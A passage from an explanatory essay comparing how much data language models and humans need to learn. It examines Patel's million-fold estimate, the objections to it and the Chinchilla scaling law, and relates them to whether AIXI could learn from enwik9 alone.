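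But these models don't test the claim, because they learn from much more than Wikipedia. Patel puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 40,000 times as much text as enwik9. Their makers also pay for data that no encyclopedia contains. Patel describes hundreds of specialists for each skill, such as lawyers and management consultants, who write sample solutions, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. In mathematics, the models also get almost unlimited practice through reinforcement learning, with reliable grading.

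Language models refute one argument against the claim, that a system trained on human writing could never surpass the people who wrote it. But they don't show how much of their ability would remain if they had been trained only on Wikipedia.

### The dispute over data efficiency

In his essay on how much data a learner needs, Patel estimates that people hear or read about 2,000 words per hour and take in around 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. He says a leading model is trained on close to a million times as much. That ratio holds for the top of his range of training data sizes, but for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens it is 50,000.

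He also gives examples outside language. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times more data than the teenager has received in total, including 16 years of experience with moving objects. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough for AI systems to do open-ended work with one.

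People who think the gap is exaggerated point out that evolution trained the human brain long before birth. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold what that training produced. He gives its size as 3 GB (it is actually about 750 MB, which strengthens his argument), with only 1–2% coding for proteins, while a leading model has terabytes of weights. He thinks evolution supplied good settings and goals for learning, and that the learning itself happens during life. He adds that even a pretrained model needs far more examples than an educated person to learn another programming language.

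Another objection is that children see, hear and touch things as well as process words. Patel accepts that this could bring a child's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would reduce the gap to a factor of roughly a hundred to ten thousand. He answers that people who are blind or deaf are just as intelligent without much of this data. This only partly answers the objection, because a blind child still hears, touches and moves, and no child grows up with text alone.

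The third objection concerns size. Larger networks learn more from each token, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, against perhaps 5 trillion weights in a leading model. Patel answers with the scaling law from a 2022 DeepMind paper on the Chinchilla models, which gives the log loss of a network with $N$ weights after $D$ tokens as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

The constant $E$ is the unpredictability of the text. The second term is the loss from having a finite network, and the third is the loss from having finite data. When a company divides its computing power optimally between network size and data, the second term is about 0.82 times the third. An infinitely large network would remove the second term, so the third could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the total loss. The amount of data could then shrink by a factor of $1.82^{1/0.28}$, or about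 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that size alone can't explain a gap of thousands or more.

The calculation is correct for networks that follow this curve. But the curve describes one way of training, and the fixed-data experiments at Stanford found better ways to train.

The million-fold figure also compares the data used by two learners that ended up with different abilities, so it doesn't show how much more data a model needs to learn the same things. After 200 million tokens, people are worse at predicting text than a small language model, and it isn't obvious that a model would need trillions of tokens merely to match them at it. People are far better at learning a new job from a few examples. A leading model knows more law, medicine and chemistry than any individual, and some of its trillions of tokens went into that.

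The inefficiency may not matter much to companies because, as Patel points out, a model learns a skill once and then uses it in billions of conversations. It matters more for the claim about AIXI, which is about what an unrestricted learner could learn from a fixed set of data.

By Patel's figures, enwik9 contains slightly more language than a person takes in before adulthood. People learn a great deal from that much language, which shows that some physical process can, so enwik9 isn't obviously too short. Present neural networks learn much less efficiently, but this is no evidence that AIXI would be inefficient, since AIXI isn't limited to what such networks can learn. If a 10 MB program, about the size of the protein-coding part of the genome, could reproduce the way people learn, AIXI would be guaranteed to predict enwik9 nearly as well as that program. But the program would be built to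 learn from faces, voices and objects it could pick up, and nobody knows how well it would learn from a billion characters of text alone.
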